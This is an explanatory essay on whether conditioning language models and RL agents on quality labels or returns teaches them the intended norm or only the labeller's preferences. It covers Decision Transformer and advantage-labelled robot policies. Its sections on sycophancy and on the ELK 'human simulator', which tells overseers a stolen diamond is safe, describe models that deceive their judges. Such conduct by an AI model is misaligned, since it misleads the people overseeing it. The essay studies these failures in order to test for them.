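# Does conditioning on quality labels teach a model values, or only to imitate the labels?

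## What a quality label is, and how to tell a learned norm from a copied label

A language model learns to write by predicting existing text, much of which is false, rude or badly made. Developers can throw away the worst of it, or train on everything and correct the model afterwards. A third option, conditional training, is to keep the bad text but attach a quality label to each piece of text. The label is a word, token, score or sentence that rates the text. When developers later want good text, they put the good label in the input and let the model continue.

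Take a small invented case. A developer trains a model on lines such as these:

> Quality: good. The capital of Australia is Canberra.

> Quality: bad. The capital of Australia is Sydney.

At use time the developer supplies only the beginning of a line, and the model completes it:

> Quality: good. The capital of Australia is

If training has gone well, the next word is "Canberra", but that doesn't show what the model has learned about the words "Quality: good". It may treat them as a sign that a true statement follows, or that something follows which the labeller (the person or program that assigned the labels) would have approved. We can tell these readings apart only where the labeller makes mistakes, so that the labels depart from the norm, which is the standard they stand for (truth, in this case). The words may also work only as a switch, so that the model writes no better than before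 when they are absent.

Real labels look much like the invented ones. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put a good or a bad marker before each sentence or line, depending on whether an automatic score reached a threshold. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, have a second language model score each document on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency. They reduce the five scores to one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and place it in front of the document. Accuracy shares a single score with factual density, so even if the judge were flawless, a "high" label would not mean that a document is true.

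### Prediction, filtering and reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. Next-token training takes a text with tokens x₁ to x_T and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this sum small:

loss = − Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the actual next tokens, regardless of their quality. Korbak (2024) notes in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that the objective therefore favours imitating whatever the text contains, including falsehoods and insults.

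Conditional training does not change this loss. It only adds the label as text before the sentence. A model that uses the label predicts the sentence better, because "Sydney" is more likely after "bad" than after "good". That small improvement in prediction is the only pressure on the model to learn what the label means.

Filtering discards the bad text and trains on the rest without labels. Korbak and colleagues' version removes any document whose average score falls below a threshold. Given unlimited data and a perfect learner, filtering and conditional training would produce the same answers to any prompt, since both imitate the text that the labeller marked good. But a filtered model misses whatever facts and turns of language the discarded text contained, and Korbak and colleagues give this loss as their reason for keeping undesirable text in the training data. A conditionally trained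 model sees all the text, but it can also write bad text on request, and it needs a label at use time.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scoring function gives it a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In the most common variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scoring function is a model that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Training on reward alone would push all the probability onto the highest-scoring answer, so developers subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from the original model. This penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

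Korbak derives the target of the penalised procedure, which is the original probability of each answer multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the total is one, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the labeller marks the answer good, and β equals 1, this is exactly the target of conditional training. Both targets then depend on the labeller's judgement, although the methods train the model differently and a finite model may learn different things from each.

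### What exact conditioning produces

The destination follows from Bayes' rule. Write the probability that an answer occurs and also earns the label "good" in two ways:

p(answer | prompt) × p(good | prompt, answer) = p(good | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, good)

Divide both sides by p(good | prompt), and the result is the formula for conditioning:

p(answer | prompt, good) = p(answer | prompt) × p(good | prompt, answer) / p(good | prompt)

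The left side is what a perfect learner would write after the good label. On the right, the first factor is how often each answer occurs in the training data. The second is how often the labeller marks that answer good. The denominator is the average approval rate, and it only makes the probabilities add up to one. (*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) applies the same step to actions in place of answers, and what that optimises is a matter for later.)

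Quality enters the formula only through the second factor, which describes the labeller. Truth, honesty or sound code can affect the result only as far as they affect the labeller's verdicts. Korbak reads the formula the same way, as a prior from internet text combined with evidence from whatever scorer annotated that text.

Suppose the developer samples many answers to the Australia prompt from an untuned model, and a hurried labeller marks them. Each answer is either correct or wrong, and its tone is either plain or confident ("is, without any doubt, Sydney"). The labeller likes correct answers but also likes confident ones.

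| Answer | Untuned model | Chance of a good mark | After conditioning on "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 40% | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| Correct, confident | 20% | 0.9 | 28.1% |
| Wrong, confident | 30% | 0.7 | 32.8% |
| Wrong, plain | 10% | 0.1 | 1.6% |

The products of the first two columns add up to the average approval rate (0.24 + 0.18 + 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.64). Dividing each product by this rate gives the last column. An answer becomes more common if its own approval rate is above 0.64 and less common if it is below.

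Conditioning raises correct answers from 60% to 65.6%, which will satisfy a developer who looks only at that figure. But confident wrong answers also rise, from 30% to 32.8%, and the plain answer "Canberra" becomes less common because the labeller finds it a little dull. Errors also become harder to spot, because the share of wrong answers that are confident rises from 75% to more than 95%. A model with these probabilities has learned the labelled data perfectly, so none of this is a failure of training.

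### Why a real network may land elsewhere

No network fits its data perfectly, and the formula can't predict its behaviour on prompts outside the data, because no one has labelled responses to them. The network's actual behaviour depends on which regularities it learns, and the same table shows how much difference that can make.

The labeller approves 70% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones. If a network links the good label only to that difference and ignores tone, correct answers again reach 65.6%, but wrong-confident answers fall to 25.8%, below their starting level. This network ends up closer to the norm than the labeller is. The labeller also approves 78% of confident answers and 50% of plain ones, a wider gap, so tone alone predicts the label better than correctness alone. A network that links the label only to tone gives correct answers 55.6% of the time after the good label,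 down from 60% before training.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to hope that a network will learn the intended norm and reasons to worry that it will copy the labeller's mistakes. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simple functions first. If the mistakes are scattered and a pretrained model already represents the intended concept well, that concept may be the simplest explanation of the labels, and the model may treat the mistakes as noise. It is more likely to learn mistakes that follow a pattern. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, is a simple rule that explains a large share of human approval, so learning it makes a model much better at predicting the labels. A preference for confident answers looks like the same kind of mistake.

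Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for a much simpler student, a linear model that minimises squared error. In the main case they treat, the labeller's error splits into a part that the student can represent, e₁, and a part that it cannot, e₂. The labeller's squared error is ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖². The student's is A + ‖e₁‖², where A is the error it would make even with perfect labels. The student is therefore more accurate than its labeller when ‖e₂‖² is larger than A, and less accurate when it is smaller. In one of their examples, two sets of labellers have the same average squared error, 5, and differ only in whether the student can represent the large error. The student's error is 6 when it can and 3 when it cannot.

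Fine-tuning a language model is not linear, so the theorem does not apply directly. It still suggests asking how easily the network can express a particular labeller's mistakes. Mistakes that depend on tone are about as easy to express as anything in language.

### Truth and predicted judgement

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is a well-known statement in AI safety research of the worry that a model will learn what its judge thinks instead of learning about the thing being judged. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions about what is happening, and people train it on scenes simple enough for them to judge with confidence.

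This training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree on simple scenes, but if a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports a theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well because a person watching would think so.

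Christiano and colleagues draw two conclusions that also apply to quality labels. If the people who supply the answers ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not. If they never make one, the two reporters have identical loss, and which one training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions before others that fit equally well.

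The authors regard inductive bias as a deeper obstacle than imperfect data, for which they see several remedies, such as penalising an answer only when a person is sure that it is wrong. They also argue that a method which finds the honest reporter on perfect data would still work with a small amount of error. A bias towards honesty that holds in the worst case has proved hard to design. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because a mere simulator of human opinion was expected to ignore much of that state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories a human would find plausible.

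In the Australia example, a direct translator would treat the good label as meaning "a true statement follows", while a human simulator would treat it as meaning "a statement follows that this labeller would pass". The second reading fits the labels better, since the labeller systematically favours confident statements. The analogy is imperfect in that Christiano and colleagues were chiefly concerned with facts that no human can check, whereas anyone can look up a capital. The quality-label version is easier to study because an experimenter can know the truth that the labeller missed.

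### What counts as having learned a value

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a value or a desire, and some of their accounts require things that no behavioural experiment could establish. The dispositionalist account requires less. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it as the view that to desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across a variety of actual and possible circumstances. The possible circumstances matter here because a correct completion after a good label shows how the model behaves in only one circumstance, when the label is present.

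*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) uses a stricter standard for values than stable patterns of output. A value-like disposition should shape perception, planning and action even when surface details vary, persist when immediate signals of approval are absent, and fit with the agent's other commitments. A "good" label in the input is very nearly a signal of approval, so a value learned from such labels should also persist without them.

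Here, a model has learned a value to the extent that it follows the norm behind the labels where the two differ, and keeps following it when the label is missing, the kind of input is new or the surrounding text favours breaking it. This definition covers only behaviour, so it does not require the model to feel or care about anything. It also leaves out the model's reasons, and some researchers would object to that. According to a University of Alabama at Birmingham report on a *Nature* paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, current tests do not prove moral competence, and better ones would have to show how and why a model responds as it does. Good behaviour on all the tests below would still not show the model's reasons.

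### Four tests

The tests turn the definition into things that an experimenter can measure. The set is home-made; none of the works above proposes it.

The simplest test is the *label-removal test*, which checks whether the good behaviour remains when the label is absent. In the Australia example, the developer deletes "Quality: good." and counts correct answers again to measure the model's default behaviour. For a perfect conditional learner, the result can be calculated in advance. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. When the input doesn't name the source, the model's prediction is an average of its predictions for each source, weighted by how likely each source is given the preceding text. The same rule applies to a mixture of good and bad text. In the example, answers marked good are correct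 65.6% of the time, and answers marked bad are correct 50% of the time. Since 64% of the data is marked good, unlabelled accuracy is 0.64 × 65.6% + 0.36 × 50%, or about 60%, the same as the untuned model's accuracy.

So a perfect conditional learner fails this test by construction, and any improvement that remains without the label must come from the way a real network generalises. The result is harder to interpret if every training text carried a label, because an input without one is then unfamiliar and the averaging rule may not describe what the network does with it. The model may also have learned to predict labels, as it does when Cui and colleagues include the label's tokens in the pretraining loss, and it could then supply its own. Passing the test doesn't show much on its own, since a perfectly filtered model gives 65.6% correct answers without a label but also 32.8% wrong-confident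 ones.

The *new-situation test* checks whether the good behaviour holds when the same label is applied to kinds of input absent from the labelled data. A developer who has labelled only geography might put "Quality: good." in front of questions about drug doses or tax law. If the model has learned that the label goes with truth, it should answer these more accurately than it does without the label, within the limits of its knowledge. If it has learned the labeller's taste instead, its answers should sound more confident, but their accuracy could rise or fall. The experimenter has to choose inputs on which truth and the labeller's taste favour different answers. In a field where confident sources happen to be reliable, copying their tone would also raise accuracy, so the test would not distinguish the two cases.

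The *labeller-error test* checks whether the model follows the labeller or the norm when the two disagree. The Australia labeller prefers a confident "Sydney" (approved 70% of the time) to a plain "Canberra" (60%). Exact conditioning matches the labeller's preference, raising the confident "Sydney" from 30% to 32.8% and lowering the plain "Canberra" from 40% to 37.5%. If the model followed the norm, "Sydney" would fall and "Canberra" would rise.

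To run this test, someone has to know the right answers independently of the labels. Li and Cai show why more labels of the same kind cannot reveal where the labeller goes wrong. If you add any quantity to the truth and subtract it from every labeller's error, the labels stay the same. *CHSM8* (2026), which concerns a chess model that follows descriptions of playing style, notes that a model can learn its own labeller's habits, and checks for this by training on one labeller's descriptions and testing on another's. This exposes habits peculiar to one labeller, but not faults that both share, such as the common weakness for confident prose.

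The last test, the *contrary-context test*, checks whether the good behaviour holds when the surrounding text encourages the opposite. The developer keeps the label but puts a series of confident mistakes before the prompt, such as that the capital of Turkey is Istanbul and the capital of Brazil is Rio de Janeiro. The developer then checks whether the model still gives "Canberra" as the capital of Australia.

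Without a label, such a passage does damage by changing which kind of text the model appears to be continuing. If it lowers the probability that the text is good from 64% to 20%, then on the averaging rule accuracy falls from 60% to about 53%, even if nothing else changes. As Castillo and colleagues observe, whoever writes the context controls that probability. An explicit label removes it from the calculation, but the context also affects the other factors in the conditioning formula. Suppose the run of mistakes makes the untuned model give wrong-confident answers 70% of the time and each of the other kinds 10%, while the labeller's habits stay the same. Exact conditioning on "good" then raises correct answers only from 20% to about 23%, and wrong-confident answers rise to 75%. The label can only reweight the answers the context has made likely, and it does so according to the labeller's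 preferences. To keep answering "Canberra" here, a model would need to favour true answers more strongly than the labels taught it to.

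## Decision Transformer: asking for a high return

In games and robotics, the environment can supply the quality label. An agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward until the episode ends. The label is the return, the sum of those rewards, so it doesn't depend on a human labeller like the hurried one in the Australia example. Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, applies conditional training to such episodes. The model learns to predict the actions in recorded episodes given their returns, and the developer then asks for a high return when using it.

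Decision Transformer is an offline reinforcement learning method, so the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions itself. Its forerunner is upside-down reinforcement learning, which Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues proposed in 2019. They suggested giving an agent the desired reward as an input and training it to output matching actions rather than predict rewards.

### From recorded episodes to actions

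A Decision Transformer takes in an episode as a repeating sequence of three items:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is a state, a is an action, and R is the return-to-go, meaning the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. If an episode has three steps with rewards 0, 1 and 2, its returns-to-go are 3, 3 and 2. The program that prepares the data can fill in these labels only after the episode ends.

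Training is next-token prediction, except that only the actions count towards the loss:

loss = − Σ log π(a_t | R₁, s₁, a₁, …, R_t, s_t)

π is the policy, the rule that gives each action its probability. When actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint, training instead minimises the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions.

When the model is used, there is no finished episode from which to compute a return-to-go, so the developer chooses a target. The model receives the target and the first state and outputs an action. The environment then gives a reward and a new state. The program subtracts the reward from the target, and the cycle repeats. With a target of 3 in the episode above, the model would receive 3, then 3 again after the reward of 0, then 2 after the reward of 1.

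In its first tests, in 2021, Decision Transformer matched or beat the leading offline methods that work without a model of the environment. The tests covered Atari games, simulated walking robots, and a puzzle in which a key picked up early opens a door much later. These results made the method popular, but most of the benchmarks favored it because chance plays little or no part in the Atari games and the walking tasks. In those tasks, a sequence of actions that worked once will nearly always work again.

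### A label that rewards luck

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) use a small gambling game to show what happens when returns depend on chance. The player chooses once among three actions. A big slot machine pays 5 half the time and loses 15 otherwise, for an average of −5. A small machine pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The safe action always pays 1.

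Suppose the recordings contain 600 plays by someone who chose at random, 200 for each action. Which of them have a return of 1? All 200 safe plays do, and so do the 100 lucky plays on the small machine. A model that fits the data perfectly will therefore play the small machine a third of the time when the developer asks for 1. Its average return is ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1, or about −0.17. Paster and colleagues work out the result for every return in the data:

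| Return requested | What the model plays | Average return achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Big machine | −5 |
| 1 | Small machine ⅓, safe action ⅔ | −0.17 |
| −6 | Small machine | −2.5 |
| −15 | Big machine | −5 |

Asking for the highest return gives the same result as asking for the lowest, and it does worse than playing at random, which loses about 2.17 on average. The request does raise the chance of winning 5 from one in six to one in two, but conditioning on a 5 guarantees nothing more (the next section gives the general theorem). The developer wanted a high average return, which the label doesn't specify.

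Six hundred million plays would not change the table, because its entries are already the exact proportions that larger samples approach. The problem comes from sorting plays by label. Every loss on the small machine is labelled −6, so among plays labelled 1 the machine always pays. Paster and colleagues report on their project's web page that they trained agents on varying amounts of data, and that the return-conditioned agent did not improve with more.

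This is a labeller-error test in which the return is the labeller. The return accurately records what happened in an episode but is a wrong measure of what the action was worth, and the model follows the return. A trained Decision Transformer did too. In the gambling game, the best average return that Paster and colleagues got from one was −0.02, while always choosing the safe action earns 1. They also tested Connect Four against an opponent that has a 20% chance of never using the rightmost column. Some episodes in the data were won only because the opponent never used that column, and the return-conditioned agent sometimes played as if the opponent would avoid it again. The agent scored 0.80 out of a possible 1.

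Their remedy, ESPER, changes the labels. They prove that a model trained this way can reliably deliver a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome reveals nothing more about how the environment will respond. ESPER therefore groups the recorded episodes so that knowing an episode's group does not help predict how the environment will respond, and labels each episode with its group's average return. In the gambling game, the episodes can be grouped by which of the three actions was taken, which gives labels of −5, −2.5 and 1. A model asked for a return of 1 then chooses the safe action every time. ESPER reached 1.0 on gambling, 0.99 on Connect Four, and 0.81 on the number puzzle 2048, where plain return conditioning reached 0.57.

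An average return still depends on the opponent. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) considers a game in which an opponent may choose the most damaging reply. A model conditioned on expected returns chose the exploitable action 99.98% of the time, and its average return in the worst case was 0.0002. Plain Decision Transformer got 0.46, mostly because it split its choices more evenly between the two actions. A version with labels based on worst-case returns got 0.9994. Removing luck from the label didn't help in this game because the goal was to do well against a hostile opponent rather than on average.

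### When asking for a high return works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a guarantee that covers Decision Transformer and simpler methods of the same kind. It rests on three conditions:

- From every starting state, the requested return occurs in the data with a probability of at least α.
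- The environment departs from a fixed, predictable response with a probability of at most ε at each step.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in the procedure above.

If an episode has H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a fully predictable environment ε is zero, so the shortfall is zero and asking for the best possible return gives optimal behaviour. A small amount of randomness can make the guarantee worthless. If an episode has ten steps, a surprise occurs once in a thousand steps, and 1% of the recorded episodes achieved the requested return, the bound on the shortfall is 10.2, but no episode can earn more than 10. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples in which the loss is about as large as the ratio of ε to α suggests, so the problem isn't just a loose proof.

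In one of their examples, no requested return makes the model choose the better action reliably. A good action succeeds 99% of the time, but the recorded player chose it only 1% of the time. A bad action succeeds 1% of the time, and the player chose it the other 99% of the time. (They state the example for a general ε, and these numbers use ε = 0.01.) The two actions therefore account for equally many successes in the data. A model asked for success picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts, although always choosing the good action would succeed in 99%. As with the confident mistakes about capitals, the label only reweights what was already in the data, and here the player's preference for the bad action exactly cancels the good action's higher success rate.

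The condition on α can also be hard to meet even when the environment has no randomness. A return describes a whole episode, so a high return appears in the data only if the recorded player did well throughout. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an environment with four states and two actions where learning to prefer the better first action takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes of H steps each, or ten billion episodes when H is 20.

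### Good halves of different episodes

Another counterexample uses an environment with no randomness and two sets of recorded episodes. The episodes in the first set all start at A and earn 0. Half of them go to a junction and take the bad exit, and the rest follow another route. The episodes in the second set all start at B, pass through the same junction, take the good exit and earn 1. The best plan from A is to go to the junction and take the good exit. The recordings contain both halves of this plan, but never in the same episode.

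Methods based on dynamic programming, such as Q-learning, find the plan easily because they estimate the value of each state by working backwards. The good exit gives a reward of 1, so the junction has a value of 1, and so does the road that leads to it from A.

A return-conditioned model can't do this. No episode from A ever earned 1, so the training data contain no examples of what to do at A when the target is 1. If the developer asks for 0, the model goes to the junction half the time, but the target there is still 0, so it takes the bad exit. Researchers call this a failure of trajectory stitching.

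The developer could cheat by raising the target to 1 at the junction. This would help a model that receives only the current state. It doesn't help a Decision Transformer, which also receives the preceding steps, because no recorded episode that began at A reached the good exit. This is a small contrary-context test in which the label specifies success, the history looks like the beginning of a failure, and the model follows the history.

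*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) turns the counterexample into theorems. It proves that for any return-conditioned method that uses only the current state and no earlier history, there is a deterministic environment, and a dataset containing every action in every state, on which the method falls at least 0.5 short of the best return. The individual rewards can't always be recovered from returns-to-go, so two environments with different rewards can produce identical training data, and no method can distinguish them from that data. The paper also proves that Decision Transformers with any length of history have a non-zero probability of failing to join episodes.

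### Requests above anything in the data

Neither the guarantee nor the theorems cover what a real network does when the developer asks for a return that never occurs in the data. Bayes' rule gives no answer, since it would divide zero by zero. The network still produces some action, and one might hope it has learned that higher targets go with better actions, even above the highest recorded return. This is the simplest form of the new-situation test, because only the number in the label changes.

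Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point that moves around a plane towards a goal, past a wall. In their easier dataset, some episodes go upwards from the starting area and others go from the left side to the goal. No episode goes from the starting area to the goal, so a request for success from there falls outside the data. A simple network that sees only the current state and the target return did almost as well as dynamic programming. Decision Transformer failed completely because it kept following the recorded upward path past the point where it should have turned.

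The harder dataset shows that the simple network's success did not come from the hoped-for trend, although it looked that way. This dataset adds a third group of episodes, which go right from the starting area and make that the most common choice there. The simple network now failed as well, and did no better than imitating the episodes with the highest returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that in the easier case the unfamiliar request had not steered the network. The network had done what most episodes did from that position, which happened to lead to a place where the label was informative again.

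The same weakness appears when high returns are possible but rare. In another of their tests, a ring of penalties surrounds the goal, and the recordings come from a random walk. A walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring than at the goal, so hardly any episode has a positive return. None of the return-conditioned methods learned to get a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually as the point approached the goal, the labels varied smoothly with quality, and the networks could generalise from them. The return-conditioned methods then did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning, a stable form of dynamic programming.

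### Against other offline methods

On standard benchmarks, whether dynamic programming or return conditioning does better depends on the recorded data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that dynamic programming beat return conditioning on most of the datasets they tried, by the widest margin in mazes where a simulated four-legged robot has to combine pieces of many aimless episodes. Decision Transformer did better on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, where the data was 25 human demonstrations that were good but not perfect, and too few for dynamic programming to estimate values well. Dynamic programming recovered when given 5,000 expert episodes of the same task. It also doesn't always win when chance is involved. In the Connect Four test of Paster and colleagues, conservative Q-learning, a strong method that learns values, scored 0.61, below Decision Transformer's 0.80.

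Zhou and colleagues give one reason why return conditioning can beat Q-learning. They construct a family of environments in which a small network of constant size can represent the best return-conditioned policy, while the network for Q-learning must grow in proportion to the number of states. This advantage depends on having expert episodes in the data. To get the same advantage without expert episodes, they train one network to predict how the environment responds and another to imitate the recorded behaviour. They then use both to generate new episodes, some of which join good parts of old ones. A return-conditioned policy trained on the generated data beat earlier offline methods on several simulated robot tasks.

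Joining episodes has remained the main difficulty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) calls it "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers and devotes a section to variants designed to overcome it.

### Labels from estimated advantage

Another reply keeps the conditioning but replaces the return with a fairer label, the action's advantage. This is the average return after taking the action minus the average return from the same state under the recorded behaviour, so it is positive when the action was better than usual. In the gambling game the average return is −2.17, so the big machine has an advantage of −2.83, the small machine −0.33 and the safe action +3.17. If we label every action with a positive advantage "positive", only the safe action gets that label, and a model asked for "positive" plays perfectly.

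The repair depends on using each action's average return. If a developer instead marks each play positive when its own result is higher than −2.17, every win counts as positive, whichever machine it came from. Of the 400 positive plays in the sample, 100 come from the big machine and 100 from the small one. The model's average return falls to about −1.4, which is worse than when it is asked for a return of 1.

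Advantage labels can also combine parts of different episodes, because each label rates a single step. Suppose the recordings in the junction example contain 100 episodes from A and 100 from B. Then 150 episodes pass through the junction and 100 of them succeed, so the junction has an average value of ⅔, while A has a value of 0. Going from A to the junction therefore raises the value and gets a positive label, even though every episode that did so failed. The good exit from the junction also gets a positive label. A model that sees only the current state and is conditioned on "positive" at each step would go from A to the junction and then take the good exit.

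Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, built such labels into a large robot policy in November 2025. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written command into movements. Its training method, RECAP, repeats three steps. First, the robot attempts a task while people record whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. Then a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Finally, the developers estimate the advantage of each recorded action from the rewards over the next few steps and the change in that prediction, reduce it to a yes-or-no label, and train the policy on all the data with the label in its input. When the robot is in use, they supply the positive label.

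Amin and colleagues prefer this to the usual alternatives for practical reasons. Methods that weight each action by its advantage leave much of the bad data unused. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each action directly, but that probability is hard to compute for this kind of model. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These gains come from the whole procedure, which also adds fresh practice and human corrections, so they don't measure the label's effect alone.

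RECAP also bears on the label-removal test. As *ExToken* (2026) describes it, the policy learns to act both with the label and without it. The unlabelled policy imitates the whole mixture of good and bad actions, and Amin and colleagues use it as a reference point. They multiply the unlabelled probability of each action by a factor:

(labelled probability / unlabelled probability)^β

With β equal to 1, the result is the labelled policy. A larger β exaggerates the difference between the labelled and unlabelled policies. If an action has a probability of 0.2 without the label and 0.4 with it, the ratio is 2, and β = 2 gives the action a weight of 0.2 × 2² = 0.8 before rescaling. The method needs the label to stay in place. If the good behaviour had spread fully into the default, the ratio would be 1 for every action and the label would have no effect.

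Advantage labels can reintroduce labelling errors, because a return is a count while an advantage comes from a network's estimate. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, argue that labels like those in π∗0.6 lose information in two ways. First, the developer subtracts one uncertain estimate from another and applies a cut-off, so small errors near the cut-off can flip the label. Second, the label enters the model as words in the prompt, far from the part that generates movements. To measure the second loss, they held the observation fixed, switched only the label, and checked whether the predicted movement changed consistently. Prompt labels produced limited separation between the predicted movements.

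Wang and colleagues train a classifier to compare two moments in an episode and judge whether the robot made progress between them. In the training data, the later moment is labelled as progress if it comes more than 30 frames after the earlier one. That rule works on clean demonstrations, but during a fumbled attempt the later moment can be worse. They acknowledge this limitation, saying that their labels track progress and not the independently judged quality of actions. They tested the classifier on separate recordings that people had annotated, including retries and failures. In a bowl-stacking task, it recognised 79.2% of the moments of real progress, against 71.1% for π∗0.6-style labels, and almost 98% of its positive labels were correct.

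They also feed the label into every layer of the part that generates movement, instead of putting it in the prompt. With both changes, the robot succeeded in 90.0% of attempts at stacking bowls and 56.7% at hanging a key. The strongest earlier method with advantage labels reached 56.7% and 33.3%. Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so the difference on the key task is 17 successes against 10, and chance could explain some of it. The policies trained on 100 standard and 100 retry-heavy episodes per task. Every episode ended in success, so the negative label only marked fumbling during successful attempts.

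## What copying labelled successes provably gains

Conditioning on a high return doesn't, in general, find the best policy. Daniel Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* compares the resulting policy with the behaviour in the data, for the case where every attempt is labelled a success or a failure and the model imitates the actions in the successful ones.

In filtering, developers fine-tune a model only on attempts that pass a check. In the ideal case, this gives the same result as conditional training, so the theorems cover both.

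### The policy and the problem it solves

Let π₀ be the policy that produced the data. Q(s,a) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues as π₀ would. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions π₀ takes, which is the chance of success from s. The conditioning formula, with actions in place of answers, gives the success-conditioned policy:

π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) Q(s,a) / V(s)

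Writing A(s,a) for the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), turns it into

π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × (1 + A(s,a)/V(s))

An action whose chance of success is 10% above average therefore becomes 10% more common.

Russo proves that this policy is the exact solution to an optimisation problem. Among all policies π, it maximises

L(π) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a)

subject to the limit

Σ_s d₊(s) χ²(s) ≤ Σ_s d₊(s) I(s)

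Here d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under π₀, and d₊(s) is the same count for successful attempts only. L is the first-order improvement. It adds up the advantages of the new actions as if the agent still visited each state as often as before. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one:

χ²(s) = Σ_a (π(a|s) − π₀(a|s))² / π₀(a|s)

The action-influence, I(s), is the square of the ratio of Q's standard deviation across actions to its mean. It is large when the choice of action strongly affects the outcome, and zero when every action has the same chance of success or π₀ always takes the same action.

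Copying successes gives the largest first-order gain available to any policy that stays within a certain distance of the data. The variation in the data determines that distance, whereas in other reinforcement learning methods with such limits, the developer chooses it.

The reason is fairly simple. L depends on how closely the relative change in each action's probability follows A/V. For a change of a given size, the match is best when the two are proportional, and π₊ changes each action by exactly A/V. The same fact produces an identity that holds at every state:

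(average advantage of π₊) / V(s) = χ²(s) = I(s)

So the relative improvement, the amount of policy change and the action-influence are all equal. Russo also shows that the true chance of success from each state, not just the first-order estimate, rises by at least the fraction I(s), so exact success conditioning can't make the policy worse.

### Two nearly equal arms

The theorem doesn't show that the policy moves far enough to be useful. Russo's example is a choice between two arms of a slot machine. One pays out 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the recorded player picked each half the time. The success rate in the data is therefore 0.5. Of the successes, 49.5% come from the worse arm and 50.5% from the better one, so those are the probabilities of the new policy. Its success rate is

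0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005

Always choosing the better arm would give 0.505. One round of copying closes 1% of the gap between 0.5 and 0.505. The action-influence is (0.005/0.5)², or 0.0001, which matches the relative improvement of 0.00005/0.5.

A developer can repeat the procedure by collecting new attempts from the new policy. Each round multiplies the odds of the better arm by 0.505/0.495, so reaching a 90% share takes about 110 rounds. If the developer instead collects new attempts after every small training step, each step points in the same direction as REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning. Copying successes for longer between rounds requires fewer new attempts, which often cost more than training.

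The identity also lets a developer check for improvement without running the new policy and labelling its attempts. The developer can compute the chi-squared divergence by comparing the two policies' action probabilities at states in the existing successes, and a small divergence means the policy has improved little.

### Why rare good actions stay rare

An action's chance of success can't exceed 1, so copying successes can multiply its probability by at most 1/V(s). If half of all attempts succeed, a perfect answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries becomes at most twice as common. The multiplier can be large only when success is rare. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, where a good action rose from 1% to 50% of choices, only about 2% of attempts succeeded.

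The chi-squared limit also discourages rare actions, and does so far more strongly than the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the old policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Moving all the probability onto one of the common actions gives a chi-squared divergence of 1/0.49 − 1, or about 1.04, while moving it all onto the rare action gives 49. The corresponding Kullback–Leibler divergences are 0.71 and 3.9.

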